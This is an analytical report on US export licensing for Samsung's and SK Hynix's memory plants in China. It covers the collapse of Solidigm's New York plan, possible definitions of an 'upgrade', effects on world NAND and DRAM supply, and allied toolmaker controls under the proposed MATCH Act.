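Dalian could have paid for only part of the project. TrendForce puts the SK Hynix group's NAND revenue at $7.53 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Dalian's share of its NAND production at 35–40%. If revenue follows output, raising Dalian's output by half would bring in roughly $1.3–1.5 billion a quarter, or $5–6 billion a year. At that rate, bringing in $45 billion would take about eight years, before subtracting costs. Mature chips would probably earn less than average, although NAND prices rose for much of 2026.

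The company therefore needed other sources of money. In October it stopped considering one of them, a share sale that might have valued Solidigm at up to $150 billion, according to Kang (2026) in *SK hynix halts review of Solidigm's US stock market listing*. The company cited volatile markets. South Korean authorities had also raised concerns about the effect on SK Hynix's shareholders.

On 4 December 2026, New York officials said that Solidigm had dropped the plan. It had ended its option to lease the land, and Commerce had still not granted the licences for the additional equipment. A spokesperson for Governor Kathy Hochul blamed the Trump administration for not clearing a path for the investment. Anthony Picente, the local county executive, said Solidigm could not get everything in place to commit "to this site, or to any site, at this time". He mentioned the missing licences and a federal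 tax credit that expires at the end of the year.

A person familiar with the decision also cited a slowdown in the NAND market. Prices fell in every product line in November, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. Under the company's own terms, the missing licences would have been enough to stop the plan, but the company might have hesitated even with them, so New York's loss of $45 billion should not be attributed to the controls alone.

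The episode is better evidence of how firmly Commerce held its position. It wanted the American plant but did not give up the limit on Dalian to get it. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on US-China relations, had said in November that nothing would go forward without White House approval.

### The upgrades at Xi'an and Wuxi

Samsung started converting its Xi'an plant from 128-layer to 236-layer NAND in 2023, according to TrendForce, and finished the first phase on 30 March 2026. It also planned to bring in tools for 286-layer NAND in the first half of 2025, enough for a small line making 2,000 to 5,000 wafers a month. Blocks and Files' *US clamps down on Samsung, SK hynix fabs in China* (2025) already listed 286-layer chips among the plant's products that September.

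The next step is much larger. The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports a target of 5,000 wafers of 286-layer NAND a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month in December 2027. Samsung confirmed that it was upgrading the plant, and said it was following US export rules and was neither expanding production capacity nor building new manufacturing facilities.

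That statement holds if "capacity" means wafers. The plant's two fabs could process 100,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *三星拟扩大西安工厂先进 NAND 产能、升级 V9 闪存产线，扩大面向 AI 数据中心的 eSSD 供应*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *三星西安V9闪存月产能拟一年扩至5万片，中国NAND格局生变* (2026) gives about the same total after the change, but it also says Samsung will install a new line in a vacant cleanroom at the second fab, with equipment due around February 2027. This is close to what SK Hynix wants to do at Dalian. The main difference may be that Samsung is retiring older production at the same time.

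It is only partly clear how Samsung could do this under a no-upgrade policy. The most likely explanation for the move to 236 layers is that Samsung brought in most of the tools before the policy took effect. Xi'an had VEU status until the end of 2025, and Samsung raised its investment in the plant by 67.5% that year, to 465.4 billion won ($334 million). If the first 286-layer tools arrived on schedule, they also came in under VEU status.

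SK Hynix upgraded its DRAM fab in Wuxi during the same period. It moved the plant from the 1z process generation to the next, 1a, which allows it to make more valuable products such as DDR5 memory. TrendForce's *Memory Giants’ China Investments Soar in 2025* (2026) relays a Korean report that the company's equipment investment in its Chinese plants grew tenfold in 2025, with about 90% of the transactions at Wuxi. Total investment at Wuxi only doubled, to 581 billion won (about $417 million), so the two figures presumably count different things.

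SK Hynix equipped its Chinese plants partly with machines from its own fabs in Korea, and sent ageing machines from China to Korea. US rules on American machines still apply to these transfers. VEU status covered them in 2025, but since January 2026 the company has had to include them in its annual licence.

Tools without American technology are a less likely explanation. Samsung's and SK hynix's plants in China rely heavily on etching machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. The newspaper also mentions a Reuters report that Samsung and SK hynix had spent two years testing Chinese-made tools. Both denied it, saying they had done no testing that violated US rules, which is narrower than saying they had tested no Chinese tools.

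BIS may also have licensed some upgrades despite its statement. The Straits Times reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, SK Hynix is authorised to make chips of up to 240 layers at Dalian, where it now makes 192-layer chips. BIS licenses items, not layer counts, so this limit would presumably be a condition attached to a licence. It would also suit Solidigm, because the successor to its 192-layer design has 240 layers. However, The Korea Times describes the annual licences as excluding upgrades altogether. When Reuters asked about the approvals, BIS only referred to its 2025 statement.

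Nobody outside the companies and the US government seems to know which tools Samsung has installed since January 2026, where they came from or whether they were listed on a licence. Early buying cannot explain the machines due in February 2027 unless they are already in China. If the machines are subject to the EAR, Samsung will need US approval for them.

### Why a fab changes its process

A NAND maker gets more storage from each wafer by stacking more layers of memory cells. This usually requires better machines, because the maker has to deposit more films and etch deeper holes through them. Samsung's 286-layer chips hold about 50% more data than the previous generation in the same area, so a plant that stays on the older process needs three wafers to produce the storage a competitor gets from two. The newer wafers cost more to make, but usually not enough to cancel out the gain.

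The Korean plants' main local competitor is Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest NAND maker. Most of its chips have 160 or 232 layers, and it makes a small number with 294. According to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in The Straits Times, YMTC had 38.5% of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% for all of 2025. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. The newspaper attributes part of the loss to the difficulty of refitting the Korean plants. It is hard to say how large a part, because YMTC was also improving its products and Samsung was upgrading Xi'an throughout this period.

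A plant using an old process can still do well when memory is scarce. In August 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily reported that even relatively old memory from the Chinese plants was selling at high margins. But each bit costs more to make with an older process, so the plant is more vulnerable when prices fall. Converting to a newer process takes two or three years, and a company that has to seek approval for tools a year at a time can't easily wait until prices fall to start.

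### The security case and the Korean objections

Kessler's reported remarks state a position but offer little argument for it. The controls presumably apply to Korean-owned plants because the machines and trained staff would remain in China if the owners left, and because Chinese authorities can put pressure on a plant while the owners stay. The conditions on SK Hynix's purchase of the Dalian plant are a mild example of such pressure.

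This reasoning applies most clearly to expansion, which puts more American machines in China, and less clearly to upgrades. A 286-layer line would give China little it lacks if YMTC could already make 294-layer chips in large numbers. But YMTC makes only a few so far, so Samsung's plan for 40,000 wafers a month would probably put its Xi'an plant ahead of most Chinese production.

Korean commentators mostly write about the cost to the companies. James Jungbok Lee makes that case and notes that Chinese state media used the Dalian dispute to urge Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. In *SK Hynix's China plans pose test for US semiconductor investment goals*, John Lee (2026) sees a growing conflict between the equipment controls and the effort to attract Korean investment. An industry official told The Korea Times that the dispute was difficult for a single company to resolve.

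The collapse of the New York plan gives this criticism some support, but it does not answer the worry about American machines in China. A better answer to that worry may be that freezing Korean plants helps YMTC, one of the companies the controls are supposed to slow down. The market figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. The controls have not made the Korean companies leave. A senior SK Hynix executive told Korea JoongAng Daily that China's share of its production was largely unchanged and that it had no plans to scale back.

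### What a definition could measure

The two plants come out differently depending on what BIS counts.

| Measure | Filling the second Dalian fab | Moving Xi'an to 286 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom space | No change, if the room dates from 2023 | Little or no change |
| Wafers per month | Up by half | About the same |
| Bits per month | Up, by an amount that depends on the chips | Up by about half for each wafer moved from 236 layers |
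| Number of layers | No increase, if the line makes 100-layer NAND | Up from 128 or 236 |

A limit on wafers would stop the Dalian plan and allow the one at Xi'an, while a limit on layers could do the opposite. A limit on bits would treat the two alike, because moving 100,000 wafers a month from 236 to 286 layers adds about as much storage as making 50,000 extra wafers on the older process. But it would also penalise ordinary good management. A plant that raises its yield, the share of chips that work, from 80% to 90% sells an eighth more memory without installing new machines.

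The number of layers in a chip is a poor guide to how advanced it is. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung to reveal 500-plus-layer NAND with 1.5Tb per die in February* compares several designs by the number of gigabits they store per square millimetre. Solidigm's 240-layer chip stores 31, slightly more than the 28 of a Samsung design with over 400 layers, because it puts five bits in each cell and Samsung's puts three. Dividing by the bits per cell gives about 6.2 billion cells per square millimetre for Solidigm and 9.3 billion for Samsung. Cell density probably tracks the capability of the chipmaking machines more closely, because the number of bits in a cell depends largely on the chip's design and control circuits.

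BIS could therefore make the definition workable by setting two caps for each plant, one on wafers per month, fixed at the level of a stated date, and one on the density of its memory cells. It would license any tool that kept the plant under both caps. If an etching machine at Xi'an wore out and its maker sold only a more capable successor, an official could call the replacement an upgrade under the 2025 statement. With the two caps, it would count as upkeep unless Samsung used it to make denser chips than the licence allowed. The reported 240-layer limit at Dalian, if it exists, is a rough version of the density cap.

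BIS would have to revise any fixed density cap, as it found when it rewrote its DRAM test twice in seven weeks. BIS could instead tie the cap to what Chinese-owned fabs sell in volume, so that the Korean plants could keep pace with local competitors but not pass them. BIS would then need good information about YMTC's production, and the limit would loosen whenever YMTC advanced.

BIS may also prefer to leave the words undefined, which lets officials judge each tool on its merits and keep something to bargain with when a company offers to build in the United States. Much of the burden of that discretion fell on SK Hynix at Dalian, where the company spent more than three months attending meetings and redrafting applications without receiving either a licence or a formal refusal.

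## What would tighter or looser licences do to the supply of memory and chips?

The Korean-owned plants in China make about a sixth of the world's NAND and a tenth of its DRAM. US licences determine whether those plants can replace worn parts, move to newer processes or grow, so they affect what data centres and makers of phones and PCs pay for memory. Most effects of a change in licensing would take months or years to appear, and their size would depend on how scarce memory was at the time.

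TSMC's Nanjing plant matters much less. It accounts for 3% of the company's capacity, a share that will probably shrink, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Annual Site License on Exports to Samsung, SK hynix* (2025). Its 16-nanometre process is several generations too old for current AI chips.

### The plants' share of world output

The third column gives TrendForce's estimates.

| Plant | Product | Share of the owner's output | Other estimates |
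|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 30–35% in 2025 and August 2026 | About 40% (The Straits Times) |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 40–45% in 2025, 35–40% in August 2026 | About 20% (Blocks and Files) |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 35–40% in 2025 | About 40% (Blocks and Files) |

TrendForce did not explain why its figure for Dalian fell. Solidigm makes all its NAND in Dalian, so its shipments can be used to check the figure. Anews' *Chinese chip firm YMTC enters global top 3 in data-storage chip shipments* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint put Solidigm at 9% of the world's NAND bits in the second quarter of 2026 and the whole SK Hynix group at 22%. Those shares imply that Dalian makes 41% of the group's output, which is close to both of TrendForce's ranges and about twice the Blocks and Files estimate.

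To find a plant's share of the world total, multiply its owner's share of the world market by the plant's share of the owner's output. With TrendForce's NAND revenue shares for the first quarter of 2026, the result is:

- Samsung: 31.6% × 30–35% = 9.5–11.1%
- SK Hynix: 17.6% × 35–40% = 6.2–7.0%
- Together: about 16–18%

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because companies earn different amounts per bit, and data-centre drives sell for much more than phone chips. YMTC, which mostly sells consumer chips, ranked third by bits shipped in the second quarter but fifth by revenue. Counterpoint's bit shares for that quarter, 25% for Samsung and 22% for SK Hynix, give 7.5–8.8% for Xi'an and 7.7–8.8% for Dalian, or 15–18% together. The total barely changes, but only because revenue overstates Samsung's output and understates SK Hynix's, and these errors cancel out.

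For DRAM, the calculation involves only Wuxi. SK Hynix had 28.7% of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, which puts Wuxi at 10–11.5% of the world total. A quarter earlier, the company's share was 24.9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung extends lead in global DRAM market with 39% share* (2026), which puts Wuxi at 8.7–10%. Wuxi is unlikely to have grown by 15% in three months, and the increase probably reflects, at least in part, SK Hynix's sharp price rises for cloud companies.

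Wafer counts avoid this problem. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect SK Hynix to have capacity for 595,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, out of about 2.05 million at the four largest makers. If Wuxi has 35–40% of SK Hynix's capacity, it has 10–12% of the four makers' total. Wuxi's share of ordinary DRAM is probably higher, because SK Hynix uses part of its Korean capacity for HBM.

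### How a fab declines

When a fab loses its licences, its machines keep running but gradually wear out, starting with the parts closest to the wafer. In an etching machine, the charged gas that cuts the wafer also eats away at the rings and plates around it, so engineers replace them regularly. Seals, filters and pumps also need replacing, but the machine's frame can last for decades. A fab can get some of these parts from suppliers outside US control or take them from idle machines.

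A memory maker has few idle machines in a boom. According to SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a filing for its US share listing, the company runs its fabs at full utilisation all year and maintains them while production continues. The slowest step then limits output. Suppose 20 identical machines etch the deepest holes on a NAND line and no other step is slower. If two of them stop because they lack a part, the line loses 10% of its output, even if every other machine keeps working.

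Worn machines also spoil more chips. A wafer goes through several hundred steps, so small losses at each step add up. If each of 500 steps ruins 0.05% of the chips, 78% survive to the end. If wear doubles that to 0.1%, only 61% survive, and the plant sells about a fifth fewer chips from the same number of wafers.

There seems to be no public estimate of how fast output would fall. The closest figure is a Korea Economic Daily forecast, cited in TrendForce's *U.S. Revokes China Chipmaking Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK hynix* (2025), that case-by-case licensing would delay equipment for routine maintenance by three to nine months. A plant with a year's stock of parts might be barely affected, but one with six weeks' stock would start losing machines well before the parts arrived. Whole machines take longer to replace. SK Hynix writes that delivery can take over a year when demand is high and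 that it reserves delivery slots early, so a plant could also lose its place in the queue if its licence came late.

A plant that receives parts but no better machines maintains its output, but its costs rise relative to those of its competitors. Cost per bit is the cost of processing a wafer divided by the number of good bits on it. If Samsung's move to 286 layers puts 50% more bits on a wafer and raises the wafer's cost by an assumed 20%, the cost per bit falls to 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 80% of the old level. A plant still using the older process then pays 25% more per bit than one that has upgraded. If it misses two such steps, it pays 56% more.

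ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest DRAM maker, shows how much the effect of that handicap depends on prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that its cost per bit for DDR5, the current standard type of memory, is over 30% higher than its three larger rivals'. Yet its operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, close to SK Hynix's 73%, because prices were high. If a leading maker spends $20 on a given amount of memory and a laggard spends $26, they earn margins of 80% and 74% at a price of $100. At $25, the leader still earns 20%, but the laggard loses money on every sale.

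Wuxi could fall behind in this way. It uses a process called 1a, and leading makers already use two newer generations, 1b and 1c. CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process equivalent to 1z, one generation behind Wuxi, and its next process is equivalent to 1a. If US officials kept Wuxi at 1a, CXMT could catch up with that next process, though Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to struggle with it without EUV machines.

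### Four licensing cases

These estimates assume that Xi'an and Dalian make about 17% of the world's NAND and Wuxi about 10% of its DRAM.

| Case | World NAND supply | World DRAM supply |
|---|---|---|
| BIS renews the licences on 2026 terms | Up 1–2% by the end of 2027, from the upgrade at Xi'an | Little change |
| BIS licenses upkeep only | No growth from these plants, whose share could fall from 17% to 13% in a year | No growth from Wuxi |
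| The licences lapse | Down 1.7% for every 10% of output the plants lose | Down 1% for every 10% that Wuxi loses |
| BIS allows expansion | Up a further 2–4.5%, from the second fab at Dalian | Little change unless SK Hynix also expands Wuxi |

If renewed licences let Samsung go on upgrading its Xi'an plant, moving 40,000 wafers a month to 286-layer chips would add as many bits as 20,000 more wafers of the older chips. Estimates of the plant's capacity range from the 100,000 wafers a month reported earlier to 140,000–150,000 in DonanımHaber's *Çinli YMTC'den büyük atılım*, so the gain is 13–20% of Xi'an's output, or 1–2% of the world's. New processes usually start with low yields, so output could dip first.

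BIS's stated policy is to license upkeep only. TrendForce expects world NAND bit supply to rise by 25–30% in 2027. If the Xi'an and Dalian plants had kept pace with that growth, they would have added output equal to about 4–5% of today's world supply. Buyers would lose less than that, because the companies could invest in Korea instead.

New capacity in Korea will take time, however. SK Hynix expects to open the first cleanroom of its new complex at Yongin in early 2027. Samsung plans to start operating another line at Pyeongtaek commercially in 2028, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix accelerate memory output amid AI boom* (2025), and SK Hynix's next Korean NAND fab will not have a cleanroom until the end of 2028. Chipmakers can install equipment only after a cleanroom opens, so an upkeep-only policy would probably do the most harm in 2027 and 2028.

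If the annual licences lapse, the effect on supply depends on what replaces them. In June 2025, before BIS announced that it would withdraw VEU status, TrendForce expected officials to approve most individual applications, with limited effects on the market, because the plants mostly use mature processes (*US to Cancel China Exemptions; Case Review Likely to be Approved*, 2025). Refusals would be much more serious. If the plants lost 30% of their output, world supply would fall by about 5% for NAND and 3% for DRAM. A complete stop would remove the plants' full share of world supply, 17% for NAND and 10% for DRAM, but nobody in Washington appears to be proposing one.

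SK Hynix would also have a legal problem in China, because it could be bound to keep up production with machines it could not repair. The Chinese regulator's conditions on its purchase of the Dalian plant cover both prices and output. They run for five years, until December 2026, and SK Hynix must then apply to be released from them.

**Expansion.** If the second Dalian fab made the same chips as the first, it would add about 4.5% to the world's NAND output in bits. If it made the 100-layer chips mentioned in Korean reports, each wafer would hold roughly half as many bits and the gain would be closer to 2%. SK Hynix had hoped to start mass production there in the first half of 2027.

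### A shortage in 2026 and perhaps a glut in 2027

The same loss of output costs buyers far more in some years than in others. TrendForce estimated that contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025 and forecast a further rise of 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). AI companies were using more computing power to run finished models as well as to train new ones, and cloud companies were buying general-purpose servers alongside their AI servers.

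Contract prices for the main kinds of NAND wafer also rose by between 20% and over 60% in November 2025, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Дефіцит NAND Flash поглиблюється*. NAND prices rose by roughly another 75% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time*.

World DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier, but the number of bits shipped had grown by only 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione*. Almost all of the increase therefore came from higher prices. Buyers evidently cut their orders only slightly when prices rise, so losing 1% or 2% of supply could raise prices by a much larger percentage.

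NAND prices began to fall in the autumn of 2026. Spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery, had dropped by about 20% since mid-to-late October, and a standard 512-gigabit part had fallen 32% in a quarter, to $14.30, according to TechRadar's *NAND prices could finally be set to fall*. Phone makers had reduced the storage in their devices, and PC makers were using up old stock. CNews' *Кристаллы NAND для смартфонов и ПК подешевели на 32% за квартал* (2026) also cites aggressive pricing by YMTC. Most NAND is sold under contract, and contract prices change more slowly. TrendForce still expected them to rise by 8–13% over the fourth quarter, despite the fall in November.

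Forecasters disagree about whether NAND will stay scarce in 2027. TrendForce expects supply to outgrow demand and contract prices to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter, with larger falls to follow, according to 聯合新聞網's *中系CSP下修訂單抵銷北美拉貨 2027年NAND Flash供需將反轉走跌*. Counterpoint expects scarcity throughout the year because most new capacity will not arrive until 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. TrendForce's view seems more persuasive for consumer chips, since makers can add bits without new fabs by adding layers or storing more bits in each cell. The case is less clear for data-centre drives, since SK Hynix has already committed at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 to 14 large customers.

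US controls on AI chips may have contributed to the expected glut, because a company with fewer AI chips needs fewer data-centre drives. TrendForce says Chinese cloud companies have cut their drive orders, partly because of a shortage of AI chips, and that these cuts are larger than the increase in American orders.

In June 2026 Wang and colleagues expected DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage that year and by a low to mid-teens percentage in 2027. If they are right, Wuxi deserves more attention than it gets, because a 10% loss of output there would add about one percentage point to an already large shortfall. The same loss at Dalian might only shrink a NAND surplus. If the new line at Dalian made mature chips, it would add to the supply of the kind of NAND whose price is falling fastest.

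### What AI data centres would notice

The Korean plants in China do not make HBM, but they could still affect its supply because SK Hynix makes HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same capacity. A 10% loss at Wuxi would be about 22,000 wafers a month. To replace that output, SK Hynix would have to use about as many Korean wafers for ordinary DRAM, including some that might otherwise have become HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that a wafer of ordinary DRAM yields over three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, so moving wafers from HBM would lose about one gigabyte of HBM for every three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM gained.

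SK Hynix might have reason to give up some HBM output to make ordinary DRAM, which earned higher margins in early 2026. But HBM prices could rise in 2027, and the company would be reluctant to disappoint its largest AI customers. It could instead let the supply of ordinary memory shrink and sell what remained at a higher price. PC and phone makers would probably suffer first from that shortage, because cloud companies have accepted higher prices to secure their supply.

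Data centres also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM for their servers. North American cloud companies' orders for server memory were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026. Current servers use DDR5, which Wuxi can now make, so lost production there could affect AI companies through server memory even if SK Hynix protected its HBM output.

The NAND plants have a more direct link to AI. Data-centre drives took 48% of all NAND bits in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. AI companies use these drives to store the data that models search and the intermediate results that models reuse when answering later requests. Solidigm specialises in high-capacity data-centre drives. If it sold all of Dalian's output to data centres, the plant would supply about 19% of the NAND they use (9% ÷ 48%). The true figure is lower because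 some of the chips go elsewhere, but Dalian is probably the Chinese plant whose loss would hurt American AI companies most.

### Who would fill a gap

No company could quickly replace a large loss of DRAM. Wang and colleagues assume that makers are using more than 90% of their capacity, so additional supply has to come from new production lines. They forecast these additions, in thousands of wafers a month:

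| Maker | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | 85 | 70 | 80 |
| Micron | 30 | 90 | 115 |
| Samsung | 15 | 50 | 110 |
| SK Hynix | 60 | 60 | 90 |

CXMT accounts for 45% of the capacity added in 2026 but only 20% of the capacity added in 2028. An early supply gap would therefore favour CXMT, while a later one would favour Micron and the Korean companies' domestic plants. These figures somewhat overstate CXMT's contribution to supply because it gets fewer bits from each wafer. Wang and colleagues expect its share of the world's DRAM bits to rise from 9% in 2025 to 12% in 2027. Its share of DRAM revenue fell to 9% in the third quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint thinks it could fall further as the Korean companies start to supply their newest HBM, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

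In NAND, YMTC is adding capacity faster than anyone could rebuild Dalian. Its first two fabs can process about 200,000 wafers a month. A third, due to start production around the end of 2026, has room for another 100,000, which would match Dalian's present capacity, and YMTC plans two more fabs after that. Its share of world NAND bits reached 16% in the third quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK Hynix are upgrading Chinese factories to produce advanced RAM* reports that YMTC told investors it aims to be the world's largest NAND maker by the end of 2027.

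Which customers lost supply would matter as much as how much they lost. Micron could compete for customers outside China, but in 2023 the Chinese government barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. SK Hynix's Chinese sales companies brought in 24% of its revenue in early 2026, and many of their customers would presumably turn to CXMT or YMTC. YMTC would find it much harder to win American data centres, because it has been on the Entity List since 2022 and Western server makers have not approved its drives. Those data centres would look to Micron, Samsung, Kioxia of Japan or SanDisk of the United States, though Kioxia has no capacity left to sell for 2027.

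Tighter licences for the Korean plants would help the Chinese companies that the controls are meant to slow. In a shortage, CXMT and YMTC already sell nearly everything they make, so they would gain mainly from higher prices. In a glut, they would gain customers who could no longer rely on Korean supply.

Higher prices have already greatly improved CXMT's finances. By the end of 2025 it had accumulated losses of about 36.65 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion) over nearly a decade, but it made a profit of $11.57 billion in the first half of 2026. Wang and colleagues attribute its recent growth mostly to prices, since bits shipped rose by only 11% in the first quarter while its average price rose by about 57%. It also undercut its rivals by only 5–10%. A cut in the Korean plants' output would push prices up too, although the plants did not cause this boom.

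Higher profits would not let CXMT buy the American machines it lacks, so its main technical obstacles would remain. The profits would help it pay for more Chinese machines and engineers, and they also give it a reason to keep making ordinary DRAM instead of HBM for Chinese AI chips. YMTC is in a similar position. According to Tom's Hardware, about half or more of the equipment in its third fab comes from Chinese suppliers, so some of what it earns from a memory shortage would go to the toolmakers that China needs to replace American ones.

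Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, warned in 2025 that restrictions on the Korean-owned plants in China could open up market space for YMTC and CXMT unless Washington also acted against those two. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, attempts something like this by pressing US allies to apply the same limits on equipment for China. 고 (2026) reports in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* that Korean analysts think the bill would burden Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese plants but might help the companies overall by delaying their Chinese rivals. Any such delay depends on whether toolmakers in Japan and the Netherlands also stop supplying YMTC and CXMT.

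## Do the controls work if allied toolmakers do not follow them?

American toolmakers cannot equip an advanced fab by themselves. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA lead in many kinds of deposition, etching and inspection, but no American company makes the lithography machines that advanced chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines and shares the immersion DUV market with Japan's Nikon. ASML depends on the German company ZEISS for lenses and mirrors, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes etching and deposition machines that compete with the American ones.

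How much a US ban achieves on its own therefore depends on the tool. A Chinese fab that can't buy an etching machine from Lam Research may get one from Tokyo Electron, in which case the ban does little more than move the sale from California to Japan. In lithography there are no American sales to ban, so the US government has to act through ASML and Nikon or their governments.

### What the Netherlands and Japan already license

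The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece, recounts how the United States stopped one such sale. The machine contained too little American content for the United States to block the sale, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised it with Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister. US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment, the export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

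In 2023 the Netherlands extended its controls to the best immersion DUV machines. According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML said in January 2024 that it did not expect to get licences that year to ship its NXT:2000 series or anything newer to China. The US required licences for two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, until September 2024, when the Dutch government took over licensing under its own updated controls. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023.

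A licence requirement still allows exports, and the Dutch government prefers to decide case by case. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that China's fabs have at least 340 DUV machines, over twice as many as at the end of 2023. More than half of them therefore arrived after the Netherlands tightened its rules. Some were probably older models that need no licence, and many went to fabs that make only mature chips. But Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, uses its DUV machines to make AI processors for Huawei.

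The United States has so far left allied governments to control most of their own countries' tools. When BIS extended the FDPR to chipmaking tools, it excluded exports from the Netherlands, Japan and certain other allies. ASML therefore needs only a Dutch licence to ship a machine to an advanced Chinese fab. A Korean deposition machine can need a US licence where a similar Japanese one does not.

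The exclusion makes sense if the allied government would refuse the same sales that Washington would. But it also applies when that government would approve them, and Congress now wants to close that gap.

US officials also have doubts about enforcement. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be running in China, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied it. Running an EUV machine in secret would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible, because it needs so much support from ASML.

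### Who may repair the machines

American companies are not allowed to maintain tools in advanced Chinese fabs. Dutch and Japanese companies are, even if their governments would no longer allow the sale of the same machine, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. For example, a fab that bought a scanner (a lithography machine) from the Dutch company ASML in 2021 can still have ASML repair it, but the American company Lam Research cannot service its etching machines in the same fab.

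Chipmaking tools need continuous servicing. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and do preventive maintenance. When the excimer laser that produces a DUV scanner's ultraviolet light wears out, for example, an engineer has to replace it. The laser usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. Engineers also install software updates and adjust the machine to the fab's process, and they can do some of this work remotely.

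Estimates vary on how long the machines would last without this support. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think all the machines would be unusable within a year. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) gives a milder forecast, that yields would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. Neither source shows how the experts arrived at these figures.

The US servicing ban, in force since October 2022, offers a partial test. Four years later, the Chinese fabs that lost American support are still running, and YMTC has become one of the three largest NAND makers by bits shipped. One year therefore looks too short as an estimate of how long etching and deposition tools can run without American support. The ban is weaker evidence about lithography, because the fabs kept their Dutch and Japanese support throughout. The evidence on etching is also limited, because the fabs could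 replace a failing American machine with one from Tokyo Electron.

ChinaTalk also doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service these machines are Chinese, and ASML and Tokyo Electron hire them locally or through subcontractors. If the companies left, the fabs could hire the same engineers at higher pay. ASML sends specialists from abroad for some jobs, and they would be harder to replace.

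Parts are probably a bigger problem than labour. A Chinese company, Beijing RSLaser, might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many components. A copied seal or valve may work well enough, but a lens or laser has to meet a much tighter standard, and a slightly worse one could reduce yields even if the machine kept running. ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows how the supply of parts would develop, partly because the proposed US law leaves it unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep delivering lasers directly to the fabs.

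### What the MATCH Act would require

That law is the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Congressional leaders have agreed to attach a version of it to the annual defence bill with "minimal changes", according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not released the final text by 4 December 2026, and the published versions differ. The House terms below come from the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Its sponsor offered the same deadline, waiver and expiry date again in June, in the House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

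| | Senate text | House text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days after the act becomes law | 240 days |
| Waiver | One, of up to 90 days | One, of up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Chipmakers covered by name | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already restricted them on 1 January 2026 |
| Licence policy | Denial | Presumption of denial |
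| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the act on 31 December 2026, allies would have until 30 May 2027 under the Senate text and 28 August under the House text. Those three extra months would matter to a Chinese fab that is stockpiling machines, although ChinaTalk considers the two versions identical in substance. With the waivers, the dates would move to 28 August and 27 October.

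Both versions contain a countrywide ban and a stricter ban for particular facilities. The countrywide ban covers tools that China and the other countries of concern cannot make in volume to the standard of the market leader. Under the Senate text, a tool would fall outside this ban only if those countries could meet 75% of their own demand for it and chipmakers elsewhere were at least as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the leading one.

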